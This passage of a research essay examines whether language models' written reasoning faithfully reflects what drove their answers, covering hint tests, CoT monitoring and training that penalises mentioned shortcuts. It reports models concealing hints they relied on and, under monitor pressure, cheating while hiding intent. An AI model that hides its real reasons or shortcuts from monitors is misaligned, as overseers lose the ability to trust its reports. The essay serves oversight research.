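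Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, text hints changed 10,276 answers. In 69.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. A second method accepted any response that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other language models.

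| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

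The two methods differ most on the professor hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword test and fail the stricter one, which probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, and Young attributes part of the increase to more explicit hints. These rates are useful for comparing models and hints within one study, but they are not fixed properties of a model.

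Claude judged that models most often left out a previous answer or an expert's opinion. Medical records contain similar cues. For example, a note might say that a senior doctor suspects sepsis. A model could predict sepsis because of that note but explain its prediction by the patient's fever and high lactate. Both facts are in the record and meet T-FIX's criteria, so the explanation could score 1 without mentioning the note.

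Results also depend on which part of the output researchers examine. In a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning but only 28.6% did so in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt may account for part of the gap, because it asked for exactly one option and did not require the final answer to give reasons. Because T-FIX scores the short explanation that comes with the answer, anyone looking for a planted cause should also read the longer reasoning where the developer makes it available.

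### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation cannot describe everything that happened in a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate about the reasons it gives.

They repeated the test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the affected explanations unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to these explanations. One replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one. The other test alters the model's weights to remove the information in a single step of the reasoning. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test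 contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

They also sampled 128 responses to each question. If n of these switch to the hinted answer and c of the n mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint and k = 16, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in the form of black squares beside the answer, extra samples made little difference.

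Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for Gemma as evidence of incompleteness. The rise is less reassuring to someone who reads a single explanation, because even if each response has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 89%.

Their last test separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the model's reasoning. To isolate the second effect, researchers can give the model the original question, without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote under the hint. Any change in the answer must then come from that reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints did act partly through reasoning that never mentioned them. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but a reader still could not see why the model had chosen those reasons over others. In the sepsis example, the doctor's note might lead the model to write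 about the fever and ignore several normal readings.

### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning seems to be most informative when the model needs it to solve the task. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reading it can expose cheating that requires explicit planning, but that models often take more direct shortcuts without writing about them. It also finds that reasoning models are more faithful than non-reasoning ones, though far from perfect. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model reading o3-mini's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks far better than one that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. The model reading the reasoning can be weaker than the one it monitors, as with GPT-4o.

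Some tasks, such as judging whether a comment is polite, probably take less step-by-step work than writing a program. For those tasks, the explanation may have less to do with how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can also compare the model's text with its internal activity. Circuit tracing builds a graph of the internal features that influenced one another as the model produced an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reports that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model wrote a plausible derivation of an answer it had been given, while the graph showed a different computation. But someone has to name the features in the graph, and a wrong name would mislead researchers just as a misaligned probe does.

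Changing the input avoids the need for names. A researcher can replace a temperature that the explanation cites with a normal one, as in an erasure test, and see whether the prediction changes. For images, Lobet and Chiaromonte keep only the pixels that the explanation highlights and ask for a new prediction. If those pixels cover a cat but the model relied on the litter box beside it, the prediction may fail because the litter box is gone.

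### Training on the explanation

Written reasoning can expose cheating, so a developer may want to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models when the training pressure was light. According to Šekrst, Baker and colleagues found that models under heavy pressure learned to cheat while hiding their intent.

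Google found a similar effect when it analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

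If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the wording would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

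Training a model to score well on expert alignment could have the same effect, though this is an inference and not a finding of Google's. Suppose a sepsis model relies on a code for the hospital ward, and its explanation cites the code. No clinician would list the code as a sign of sepsis, so the claim scores 0. The score can rise if the model stops using the code or if the explanation leaves it out. If the code helps to predict the label, ignoring it reduces accuracy, but leaving it out of the explanation does not. Training that rewards both accuracy and alignment would therefore favour the omission. The explanations would look more expert, but they would no longer show the mismatch that might have led someone to investigate.

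The comparison with Google's run is imperfect because an alignment score rewards good reasons as well as punishing bad ones, and because a developer could apply it only to the final explanation and leave the reasoning alone. But Šekrst describes a warning from Korbak and colleagues that training the final output can also shape the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Light training might do little harm, and some of it might even teach the model to use better evidence.

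A developer could find out by planting the ward code. Suppose that before alignment training, deleting the code changes 80 of 100 predictions, and the explanations for 30 of those 80 mention it. If deleting it after training still changes 80 predictions but only 5 explanations mention it, the training has changed the explanations but not the model's reliance on the code. If deleting it after training changes only 10 predictions, the model has largely stopped using it.
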